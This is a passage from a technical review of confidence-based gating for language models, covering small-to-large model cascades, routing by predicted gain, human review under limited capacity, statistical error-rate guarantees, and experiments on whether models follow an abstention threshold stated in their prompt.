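The cascade was clearly worthwhile on easy science questions when the small model was much smaller than the large one. On medical questions it did no better than random routing, and sometimes did worse.

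The choice of judge also mattered. When Llama 1B judged its own answers, the cascade with Llama 8B came out 4% to 14% below zero on all four tests, mostly within one standard error. Using the large model to judge an answer costs less than using it to answer the question, because as a judge it only reads the answer and produces one token. To answer the question, it would have to write out its reasoning, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens in the experiment.

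A further test simulated 1,000 questions arriving in sequence, with human feedback on the referred ones. The Llama 1B–8B cascade accumulated less risk than either model alone on both science sets and MedMCQA, but not clearly on MedQA. Each model alone could also refer questions to a person. The risk formula counts no errors on referred questions, so the result depends on those people always being right.

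### Routing before or after the answer

A cascade pays for the small model's answer even when it throws that answer away. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, timed Qwen3-4B at 12.8 milliseconds per question and Qwen3-8B at 19.6. If $C_s$ and $C_\ell$ are the two costs and the program escalates a share $q$ of the questions, the cascade is cheaper than using the large model alone when

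$$C_s + qC_\ell < C_\ell, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q < 1 - \frac{C_s}{C_\ell}.$$

For these two models, the limit is about 35%. If the large model cost twenty times as much as the small one, the limit would be 95%.

A router can avoid a wasted call to the weaker model by choosing from the question alone, before either model answers. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing* (2025) describes one such router, the Confidence-Driven LLM Router. Training involves sampling several answers to each question from a weak and a strong model and comparing the two models' semantic entropy. A classifier then learns to predict from a question's text which model should answer it.

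The router predicts how well a model will do on a kind of question, but it can't detect a mistake in a particular answer. Its training labels are also unreliable because they are based on semantic entropy, which misses falsehoods that a model repeats. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* examines a different problem with labels based on correctness. The small model may answer a question correctly in one run but fail after a harmless rewording or with another random sample.

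A router can also score the small model after it has read the question but before it writes anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a classifier on the model's activations at that point. On math questions, a router between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B matched the stronger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost.

If the program does wait for an answer, it can use more kinds of score. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of them on 14 datasets. Eight small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, passed low-confidence questions to Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o mini. The best three scores were a classifier on the small model's activations, the same kind of classifier trained only on the other 13 datasets, and perplexity, which is computed from token probabilities. Verbal confidence did badly, whether the model gave it with the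 answer or in reply to a follow-up question. P(True) was erratic, working well for Phi-3.5-mini on a set of arithmetic problems but failing for the same model on common-sense questions.

Much of what the classifier learned from other datasets carried over, at least across 14 public benchmarks. This eases the earlier concern about using such a classifier on unfamiliar questions.

Chuang and colleagues also found that the distribution of scores depended on the small model and the scoring method, and hardly at all on the dataset. An operator can therefore use old questions to find a threshold that will escalate about 20% of new ones. But if a model's scores are just as high on a hard dataset as on an easy one, that threshold will escalate about 20% of the questions in both and let through more errors on the hard one.

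The most accurate first model isn't always the best one to start with. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested three models as the first step before escalating to Qwen3 235B on hard mathematics problems. Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate on its own than Llama 3.1 405B, but the best cascade started with the 405B model because it was better at judging its own answers.

Cascades that use such scores do outperform single models on average. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built them from a pool of eight models, choosing the best models and thresholds for each budget. Across five benchmarks and nine scores, two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing more than two models didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

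### When both models fail on the same questions

A longer cascade adds so little partly because the next model often gets the same questions wrong. Wang and colleagues give figures for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on a mix of general knowledge, common-sense and science questions, and the full breakdown can be calculated from them.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 56.5% | 5.3% |
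| Small model wrong | 12.4% | 25.8% |

The small model is wrong on 38.2% of questions. If a perfect error detector escalated exactly those questions, accuracy would rise from 61.8% to 74.2%, but about two thirds of the calls to the large model would gain nothing because it gets those questions wrong too. Escalating every question gives only 68.9%, because on 5.3% of questions the small model is right and the large model is wrong.

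The program should therefore rank questions by the expected gain from escalating them,

$$G = \Pr(\text{small wrong, large right}) - \Pr(\text{small right, large wrong}).$$

This applies the previous section's point about checks to escalation and adds a term for the damage that a second model can do. Wang and colleagues estimated the two probabilities with two small classifiers trained on questions that both models had answered. When the program escalated a quarter of the questions, accuracy was 63.5% if it chose them at random, 65.2% if it chose by entropy, 66.1% if it chose by the predicted chance that the small model was wrong, and 67.6% if it chose by $G$. Choosing by $G$ recovered about four fifths of the gap between the two models. Some other rates in the paper imply larger gains than these accuracies show, so the exact margins are somewhat uncertain.

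Bouchard derives how much a score loses when it mostly reflects difficulty that both models share. For a two-model cascade, averaged over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%, the accuracy gained over random escalation is

$$\pi_s(1-\pi_s)\left(A_s - \tfrac12\right) - \pi_\ell(1-\pi_\ell)\left(A_\ell - \tfrac12\right),$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_\ell$ are the accuracies of the two models. $A_s$ is the score's AUROC on the small model's answers, and $A_\ell$ measures how well that same score happens to rank the large model's answers.

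Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large one 70%, and $A_s$ is 0.8. If the score gives no information about whether the large model is right, $A_\ell$ is 0.5 and the average gain is 7.2 points. If low scores also tend to fall on questions that the large model gets wrong, so that $A_\ell$ is 0.7, the gain falls to 3.0 points, even though the score detects the small model's errors equally well in both cases.

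Bouchard found the same pattern in simulations with a third model. With scores at an AUROC of 0.9, adding the third model was worthwhile on four of five benchmarks when the scores tracked only the current model's correctness, but the benefit did not persist when they also tracked shared difficulty.

Shared errors also weaken the alternative of asking several models and trusting the majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so choosing the right model for each question would have improved accuracy considerably, but counting votes didn't identify that model.

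Stronger models may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong, and found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Accurate models make fewer errors, but when both are wrong, a gate that escalates on disagreement is less likely to catch the error.

People may fail on different questions from a model, so human review may be useful even where a larger model would add little. But some questions have no settled answer, and even experts disagree about them. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* describes a router that learns from examples with several labels each. It separates uncertainty that an expert could resolve from uncertainty in the question itself, and avoids calling an expert for the second kind.

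### When reviewers have limited time

The cascade that Fanconi and van der Schaar tested sets a price for each referral but doesn't limit the number of referrals. A hospital or claims office has a fixed number of reviewers, so a threshold computed from prices may send them more cases than they can read.

Suppose the costs in the earlier example of 1,000 answers stay the same, including 2 for a review, but the gate can only deliver an answer or send it to a person. Delivering an answer costs 4.5 on average in the 0.55 band and 8 in the 0.20 band, so the gate should send both bands, 250 cases in all, to a person. If the reviewers can handle only 90 cases, the best choice is to send them the 0.20 band and deliver the rest. The gate then behaves as if a review cost between 4.5 and 8. One more review slot would save 2.5, which helps the operator estimate what more staff would be worth.

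With a fixed number of slots, the threshold depends on which other cases are waiting. An answer with a score of 0.4 might get a review on a quiet day and go straight to the user on a busy one. Wang and colleagues prove that, for $k$ escalations, choosing the $k$ cases with the largest expected gain maximizes expected accuracy. If the program had chosen a case with a smaller gain than one it left out, swapping the two would raise the expected accuracy. For cases that arrive one at a time, they suggest adjusting the threshold to keep the escalated share at the desired level.

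Ranking is also less sensitive to bad calibration. A gate that sends the 90 lowest-scoring cases to review would pick the same 90 with the overconfident scores from the earlier example as with the correct ones. With a fixed number of review slots, however, the operator can't control the error rate, which rises whenever harder questions arrive. Cascades with a proven error bound do control it, but they need enough reviewers to handle however many cases must be escalated to meet the bound.

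As with checks, the least confident answers aren't always the ones to review first. When review times vary, it is usually better to rank answers by how much each minute of review would raise their chance of being right. Suppose that reviewing an answer about a clearly written insurance policy would raise its chance of being right by 40 percentage points, and reviewing the reading of an almost illegible form would add only 10. If the policy takes ten minutes to read and the form takes two, the gains are 4 and 5 points per minute, so the form comes first.

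### The reviewer's accuracy and the displayed score

The value of a referral depends on how often the reviewer is right. In the full version of the cost example, which also allows checks and refusals, the gate sends only the 90 answers in the bottom band to a person. If the reviewer is wrong on 15% of them, the expected cost of a review rises from 2 to 3.5, which is more than the 2.5 cost of refusing. Referring these answers is worthwhile only if the reviewer is right more than 95% of the time. An operator should measure the reviewer's accuracy on escalated cases, because they are likely to be harder than average and results from ordinary cases may overstate it.

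The cascade experiments don't supply that figure, since Fanconi and van der Schaar simulated the human feedback and the other cascades ended with a model. They also don't show whether seeing the score would change a reviewer's verdict. It plausibly could, because people tend to go along with a machine's advice (automation bias), and a reviewer who sees "confidence: 0.2" beside a right answer may look for a reason to reject it. But the score could also help a reviewer who is short of time decide where to read closely. An operator could test this by showing the score on a random half of the cases and comparing how many right and wrong answers reviewers overturn in each half.

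Reviewers who can't see the score still know that the gate sends them doubtful cases. In the example's bottom band, 80% of the model's answers are wrong, so a reviewer could do fairly well by rejecting them all unread. An operator can discourage this by mixing in a few answers that the gate would have delivered. If 10 of the 90 review slots go to randomly chosen answers from the top band, 10 bottom-band answers go out unreviewed, which costs about 75 units net at the example's prices. The operator also gets a regular sample of how often confident answers are wrong, which the learning cascade lacked.

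## Gates with a guaranteed error rate

If an operator measures a gate's error rate on a sample of past answers that happens to be easy, the error rate in service will be higher than the measured one. To guarantee an error rate despite this risk, the operator tests the gate on calibration data, a random sample of questions with answers already marked right or wrong. The operator keeps a threshold only if the results would be very unlikely for a gate whose true error rate was above the target.

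### From 59 answers to a guarantee

Suppose that a gate with a fixed threshold delivers 59 of the answers in the calibration data, and all 59 are right. If the true selective risk were $r$, the chance of seeing no errors would be $(1-r)^{59}$. At $r = 0.05$ this is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485,$$

and at any higher $r$ it is smaller still. So either the true error rate is below 5%, or the sample was one that had less than a 5% chance of occurring. With 58 answers the figure is 0.051, so 59 is the smallest number that works.

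The 95% confidence describes the testing procedure, not any one gate. If many operators used this procedure to test gates with a true error rate of 5% or more, fewer than one in twenty of those gates would pass. An operator whose gate has passed can't tell whether its true error rate is below 5% or it is one of those exceptions.

Most gates make some errors in calibration, and the Clopper–Pearson bound covers that case. With $k$ errors among $n$ delivered answers, the bound $\bar r$ is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly $\delta$:

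$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, \bar r^{\,i}\, (1-\bar r)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the operator's accepted risk that the guarantee is false, such as 0.05. With no errors, the formula reduces to $(1-\bar r)^n = \delta$, as above. Each error means more answers are needed. A 5% guarantee requires 93 delivered answers if one is wrong, 124 if two are and 208 if five are. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the top band had 25 errors in 500. Its measured error rate is 5%, but the bound is 6.9%. The band would qualify for a 5% guarantee only if it had 16 or fewer errors.

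The bound holds however the model works, even if the scores are not calibrated. If the scores are poor, the gate delivers fewer answers. But the calibration questions must be a random sample of the questions the gate will receive in use. The guarantee covers only the answers the gate delivers from the model. If the gate defers doubtful questions to a person, as in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the guarantee does not cover the person's answers.

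Conformal methods are a wider family of techniques that use labelled examples in this way. They typically require only exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. Some bound the error rate only on average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. This is a weaker guarantee, because the chance that a gate built from one sample exceeds the limit can be much higher than one in twenty.

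### Choosing a threshold after seeing the data

In practice, an operator tries many thresholds and keeps the one that delivers the most answers. Each threshold with too high an error rate could pass by luck. If 101 such thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds deliver mostly the same answers, so the real chance is lower, but the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

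*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as testing many hypotheses at once. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies it to 101 thresholds from 0 to 1. Each must pass at a confidence level of $1 - 0.05/101$, and the gate uses the lowest that passes. If none passes, the model declines every question. With this correction, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% takes 149 error-free answers instead of 59.

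Fixed-sequence testing avoids that problem. The operator puts the thresholds in order before looking at the data, usually from strict to lenient, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can end on a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance however many thresholds follow it. The starting threshold can't be too strict, because one that delivers only 40 answers fails a 5% test even if all 40 are right. An operator with plenty of labels can instead choose a threshold on one part of the data and test only that threshold on the rest.

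All these methods are easier to use when the score is hidden from the model. Moving a hidden threshold changes which answers the gate delivers but not the answers themselves, so one set of labelled answers can test all 101 thresholds. If the model could read the threshold, its answers might change when the threshold did, and the operator would have to generate and label new answers for each setting.

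### Is the answer right, and does the question have one?

A gate can fail by delivering a wrong answer to an answerable question, or by delivering any answer to a question that has none, such as one with a false premise. Wagner (2026) tested whether one score can detect both failures in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, using five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. On the SelfAware dataset, a classifier using a model's activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. The same kind of classifier reached only 0.54 to 0.67 using the output probabilities, although these indicated fairly well whether an answer was right (0.64 to 0.84).

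The scores of 0.97 to 0.99 overstate what the activations add. A classifier given only the question's words scored 0.87, because the unanswerable questions in SelfAware differ from the answerable ones in topic and vocabulary.

Wagner therefore also built matched groups of questions about one type of fact, such as capitals. For capitals, a TRUE item pairs a country with its capital, a FALSE item pairs the same country with another city, and an UNKNOWN item concerns a real country that a small model probably knows little about, such as Nauru or Comoros. UNKNOWN items have correct answers, but the model can't be relied on to give them. Wagner picked these countries by prominence before running the models, and counted any answer to an UNKNOWN item as an error, even a correct one. The table shows how well each signal separated the UNKNOWN items from the others.

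| Facts | Model | Groups | AUROC, activations | AUROC, output | Guarantee for the three-way gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Gemma 2 2B | 59 | 0.98 | 0.55 | Yes, pooled with languages |
| Languages | Gemma 2 2B | 28 | 0.93 | 0.42 | Yes, pooled with capitals |
| Currencies | Gemma 2 2B | 28 | 1.00 | 0.55 | No |
| Capitals | Qwen2.5-3B | 59 | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Languages | Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 0.87 | 0.45 | No |

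The pooled gate made an error in one of the 51 groups it answered, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at 7.4% with 90% confidence, against a target of 10%. But Wagner excluded currencies after seeing that the gate couldn't reliably tell TRUE from FALSE there. This is the same problem as trying many thresholds without a correction, so the 90% confidence level isn't fully justified, and Wagner doesn't present the result as a main one. The AUROC figures are stronger evidence, and they show that activations can reveal a gap in a model's knowledge when its output probabilities don't.

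On SelfAware, Wagner set two limits. A gate could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and let through at most 50% of the model's wrong answers to answerable ones. Both limits had to hold together at 90% confidence. The next table gives the share of the model's correct answers that each gate let through on fresh test questions. A dash means the gate did not qualify for the guarantee.

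| Gate | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence only | 12% | – | 27% | 31% | – |
| Answerability only | – | – | 55% | 44% | 35% |
| A threshold on each | – | – | – | 75% | 47% |
| Both combined in one score | 88% | – | – | 81% | – |

Gates that used answer confidence alone had to withhold most of the correct answers to keep the unanswerable questions out. Where the gate passed, using both signals left more coverage, but each model had only 8 to 17 correct answers in the test data, so the 88% is seven out of eight. Qwen2.5-3B failed with every gate because each let one of the 28 unanswerable questions through, which put the upper bound on the error rate at 16%.

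Whether a gate qualified for a guarantee also depended considerably on the random split of the data. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits with a threshold on each signal, and the gate qualified 18 times for Gemma 2 2B and 68 times for Llama-3.1-8B. The guarantees mostly held. For Gemma, results on the test data broke a limit in at most one of the 18 cases.

Even a valid guarantee of this form allows many wrong answers, because neither limit caps selective risk. Llama-3.1-8B got 42% of the answerable questions right. Out of 100 such questions, a gate with 75% coverage delivers about 32 of the 42 right answers, and could also deliver 29 of the 58 wrong ones without exceeding the 50% limit. Nearly half the delivered answers would then be wrong. In calibration, the gate let through 3 of 18 wrong answers, but the guarantee only limits that share to 50%.

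The signal was weaker on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73 from activations and 0.50 to 0.58 from output probabilities. For four of the five models, gates using the activations were guaranteed to answer at most 15% of the false-premise questions, but they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound ones.

Wagner used the same score, still hidden from the model, to decide when to tell Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption. When every question carried that instruction, the model objected to 74% of the false premises but also to 57% of the sound ones. When a gate added it only to the 35% of questions with the lowest scores, the model objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. Adding it to a random 35% gave 26% and 20%, so choosing the questions by score made the model's objections more selective.

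### Bounding the loss from a cheaper answer

When a gate chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one, the operator may care less about the total error rate than about the errors that come from saving money. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) bounds these for reasoning models, which can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A fast version of the model answers first without the reasoning, and the gate keeps that answer if its uncertainty score is below a threshold. Otherwise the slow, thinking version answers. For questions with a checkable answer, the loss is 1 if the fast answer is used and is wrong where the slow one would have been right, and 0 in all other cases. The guarantee is

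$$\Pr(\text{average loss} \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where the average runs over all questions, including those that the thinking model answers at no loss.

With $\alpha$ at 5% and a limit of 3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the average loss was 2.1%. The gate sent 21% of questions to the thinking model and saved 38% of the tokens. Choosing the threshold by the measured loss, without a bound, gave an average loss of 3.5%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the limit was 8%, and the average loss was 6.2% with the bound and 9.6% without it.

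These experiments computed the bound with a normal approximation, which can be too optimistic when losses are rare. In a simulation of that case with 500 calibration answers, the approximate bound led to a threshold whose error rate was over the limit in 11.7% of runs, more than the 5% allowed. The exact binomial bound did so in 4.3%.

The guarantee does not cover the thinking model's own mistakes. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that these add to the bounded loss. On ZebraLogic, the thinking model gets 10.8% of the puzzles wrong, so with a loss limit of 8%, the user could see an error rate of up to 18.8%.

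*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) describes a gate that uses only the question. The gate converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple classifier estimates from it whether the cheaper model, Mixtral-8x7B, can safely answer. A question is unsafe if Mixtral gets it wrong and GPT-4, which costs about 24 times as much, gets it right. The gate guarantees, with 90% confidence, an upper limit on the share of unsafe questions among those it sends to Mixtral.

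On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the gate had a limit of 30% on the unsafe share of the questions it sent to Mixtral. It sent 37% of the questions, and 28.0% of those were unsafe. A threshold tuned on held-out data without a bound sent 60%, and 31.7% of those were unsafe. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, with a limit of 20%, the gate sent 90% and 19.1% of those were unsafe, a small improvement on the 22% or so that would have been unsafe if every question had been sent. The formal guarantee also has a gap, because Uddin and Bauer searched many thresholds without a correction. They relied instead on seeing in their data that the unsafe share almost always falls as the threshold rises.

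They also give a useful test of whether a limit is within reach at all. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions that are safe and $\alpha$ the limit on unsafe ones. The gate can meet the limit only if, at some threshold,

$$\frac{\text{share of safe questions accepted}}{\text{share of unsafe questions accepted}} \ge \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\alpha}.$$

For Mixtral on GSM8K the right-hand side is 1.28, so even a weak classifier can succeed. For Code Llama 34B on MMLU it is 10.9, which is probably too high for a gate that sees only the question. The same formula works for a gate on answers, with "right" in place of "safe". If a model is right 78% of the time, its gate must accept right answers at 5.4 times the rate it accepts wrong ones to reach a 5% error rate.

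The percentages in these guarantees aren't comparable because they measure different errors as shares of different totals. Suppose a cheap model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions. The gate delivers 400 of its answers, of which 60 are wrong, and the expensive model would have got 40 of those 60 right.

| Guarantee | Errors counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 60 wrong answers delivered | 400 answers delivered | 15% |
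| Wagner's limit on wrong answers | 60 wrong answers delivered | 300 wrong answers | 20% |
| Uddin and Bauer | 40 that the expensive model would have got right | 400 answers delivered | 10% |
| PAC reasoning | 40 that the expensive model would have got right | 1,000 questions | 4% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 4% error rate, but a user who receives a cheap answer has a 15% chance of getting a wrong one.

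### Second Guess: a gate without a score

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a gate that compares two answers instead of using a numerical score. A program asks the model a multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" to the options the second time. The gate delivers the answer if the model picks it both times and withholds it otherwise. The program shows the model neither its first answer nor any sign of doubt about it.

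Across four small models and four benchmarks, with 100 questions for each pairing, the gate delivered 1,129 of 1,600 answers (71% coverage). Of the delivered answers, 29% were wrong, compared with 40% before gating. The gate stopped half of the 644 wrong answers and 149 of the 956 right ones. The models chose "I don't know" only 32 times, so nearly all of the effect came from switches between ordinary options. The extra option seems to work mainly by changing the prompt slightly, which is enough to make a model switch its answer when it was guessing.

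Second Guess has no threshold, so an operator can't reduce coverage to get a lower error rate, and it comes with no guarantee. But an operator could still compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, which requires only the counts of delivered and wrong answers. With Qwen3-4B on common-sense questions, the gate delivered 94 answers, 11 of them wrong, which gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 19% at 95% confidence. With Llama-3.1-8B on graduate-level questions, it delivered 54 answers, 32 of them wrong. A bound computed from the common-sense questions would be no use for graduate-level ones.

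### What breaks a guarantee

A change in the mix of questions can break a guarantee even if the gate handles each type of question as before. Suppose 2% of the delivered answers to easy questions are wrong, and 20% of those to hard questions. The overall error rate is 3.8% if hard questions make up a tenth of the delivered answers, and 11% if they make up half.

A good uncertainty score gives some protection when the questions differ from those used to set the threshold. *PAC Reasoning* set a threshold on MATH-500 and then mixed in problems from AIME, a harder competition. As AIME's share of the test rose from 10% to 30%, the average loss stayed near 2%, within the 3% limit, because the harder problems got higher uncertainty scores and went to the thinking model. But the token savings fell from 19% to almost nothing. On AIME problems alone, the gate sent 98% to the thinking model and used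 a third more tokens than that model would have used without the gate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that, for Qwen and Gemma models, a threshold carried over from another question set can lead the gate to deliver no answers.

A score that stays just as high on harder questions, like the scores Chuang and colleagues measured in small models, is dangerous because the gate's coverage doesn't drop even though more answers are wrong.

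A new model version also ends the guarantee. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which certifies a system for checking mathematical answers, states that its guarantee covers the complete frozen pipeline, from generating candidate answers to choosing one. A new prompt, a new scoring method or a vendor's unannounced update to a hosted model therefore requires new calibration data. An operator can fix the model version where the vendor allows it, and should otherwise expect to collect a few hundred new labels at each update.

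A guarantee on average loss can also hold while failing users who ask certain types of question. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined PAC reasoning by type of question. On ZebraLogic, with token probabilities as the score, the average loss was 6.0%, within the 8% limit. But some groups of puzzles, including the largest puzzles, exceeded the limit, by a combined 10.3 percentage points. Giving each group its own threshold brought every group within the limit but reduced the token savings from 28% to 11%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the savings rose from 9% to 14%, possibly because some groups could use a more lenient threshold.

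Each group's threshold needs its own calibration data. For a 5% limit on selective risk, ten groups need at least 590 delivered answers in total, even if none is wrong. Each group's guarantee also has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one of the ten is false can reach 40% unless the operator corrects for it. An operator also can't keep dividing the questions into smaller groups until every user is covered. Huang and colleagues point out that a PAC guarantee for each individual question is possible only if the gate sends almost everything to the thinking model.

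## Telling the model the threshold or applying it outside

An operator could skip the gate, write the threshold into the prompt and let the model decide when to decline. This would remove the need for the marked answers and extra model calls that most gates require. The prompt would state the minimum probability of being right but give no score, so the model would have to judge how likely its own answer is to be right. Experiments that compare a stated threshold with a hidden one therefore don't test whether to show the model a score, though one of them comes close.

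### A scoring rule in the prompt

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a guess never scores worse than declining. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating a different scoring rule in the prompt with each question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal $t$, a number between 0 and 1. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so the model should follow Chow's rule and answer when $p$ is above $t$ and decline otherwise.

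Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives an equivalent scale, on which a right answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. The average over $n$ questions is the utility

$$U_t = \frac{n_{\text{right}} - \frac{t}{1-t}\, n_{\text{wrong}}}{n} = \text{coverage} \times \frac{a - t}{1-t},$$

where $a$ is the share of delivered answers that are right. At $t = 0.75$, each wrong answer cancels three right ones. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, has a utility of 0, the same as if it had declined all 100. If it gets only 55 right, its utility is −0.2.

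A scoring rule can change how often a model declines. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of questions when the prompt contained only the question, and to 1.5% when the prompt told it never to abstain. But a model that follows a threshold must also decline more often when the threshold is higher, and must decline the questions it is likely to get wrong.

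### What moved abstention

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the threshold and the wording of the prompt separately. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each checkpoint received 1,000 short questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold, which ranged from 0.5 to 0.99, and stated the credit for abstaining. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Another language model graded each reply as right, wrong or an abstention, and agreed with hand-checked labels on 97% of a random sample.

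At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered the rate by 5.5 points, though under the rule a higher threshold should raise abstention. The table shows the share of questions declined and includes three of the eight other models that Moon tested.

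| Model | Rule alone, 0.5 | Rule alone, 0.9 | With the line, 0.5 | With the line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

A model that already declines 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 cannot decline many more. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 could have declined many more, but the share they declined rose by only about three percentage points.

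Wording had much larger effects. When Moon stated the 0.75 rule as a three-point penalty for errors, adapting a prompt from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the checkpoints declined 24% of questions. With two paraphrases of the rule, they declined 35% and 10%. They declined 55% when told to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, with no threshold given. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question cut the rate under the standard rule from 20% to 9%. An operator who edited a prompt to get shorter replies could therefore halve the number of refusals without changing the threshold.

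Decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. A model whose confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the threshold should decline at 0.9 every question it declines at 0.5. Across five thresholds without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 broke it most often. These reversals make a model's refusals hard to predict, but they don't prove that it ignored the rule, because the stated threshold may have changed its confidence in the answer.

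With the rule alone at 0.75, all 12 checkpoints had negative utility, from −1.08 to −0.23, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### Giving the model the probability as well

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its own chance of being right. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule. Moon then asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, for example, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9.

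Moon scored each model by how much the threshold changed its choice in cases where it should, minus how much it changed the choice in cases where it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

A model that applies the rule loosely also scores well below 1, so Moon estimated the stated probability at which each checkpoint switched from abstaining to answering. The final OLMo 3 switched at 55% under a threshold of 0.5, at 64% under 0.75 and at 68% under 0.9. Its switch point rose with the threshold, but only about a third as much. For the final Tulu 3, the estimates were 11%, 7% and 5%, so its switch point fell as the threshold rose.

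Part of the difficulty seems to be applying the rule to a real answer. When the prompt described a quiz only in general terms, without a question or an answer, Tulu 3's score rose from 0.05 to 0.48. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even with its own answer shown, yet its abstention on ordinary questions barely changed with the threshold. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the stated probability, so in some cases they may have departed from the rule because the two differed.

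This is the only part of the study in which the models saw something like a confidence score. It can't show whether seeing the score would steer the answer, because the answer was fixed. Moon also chose the probabilities rather than measuring them. But the result suggests that putting the score and the threshold in the prompt isn't enough for a small open model to replace the gate.

### The same threshold in a gate

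Moon also built a simple gate for comparison. The model is told never to abstain and answers every question. The program then obtains P(True) for each answer in a fresh conversation, calibrates this score using answers already marked right or wrong, and delivers the answer if the calibrated score is above $t$.

When the threshold is hidden from the model, raising it doesn't change the answers or their scores, so coverage either falls or stays the same. This holds even if the score predicts correctness poorly, so this pattern doesn't guarantee good results.

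The next table compares the gate with the models' own decisions when the prompt included both the rule and the "I abstain" line. All figures are averages over the 12 checkpoints, so they fit the utility formula only approximately.

| Threshold | Coverage, model | Coverage, gate | Right answers among those delivered, model | Right answers among those delivered, gate | Utility, model | Utility, gate |
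|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

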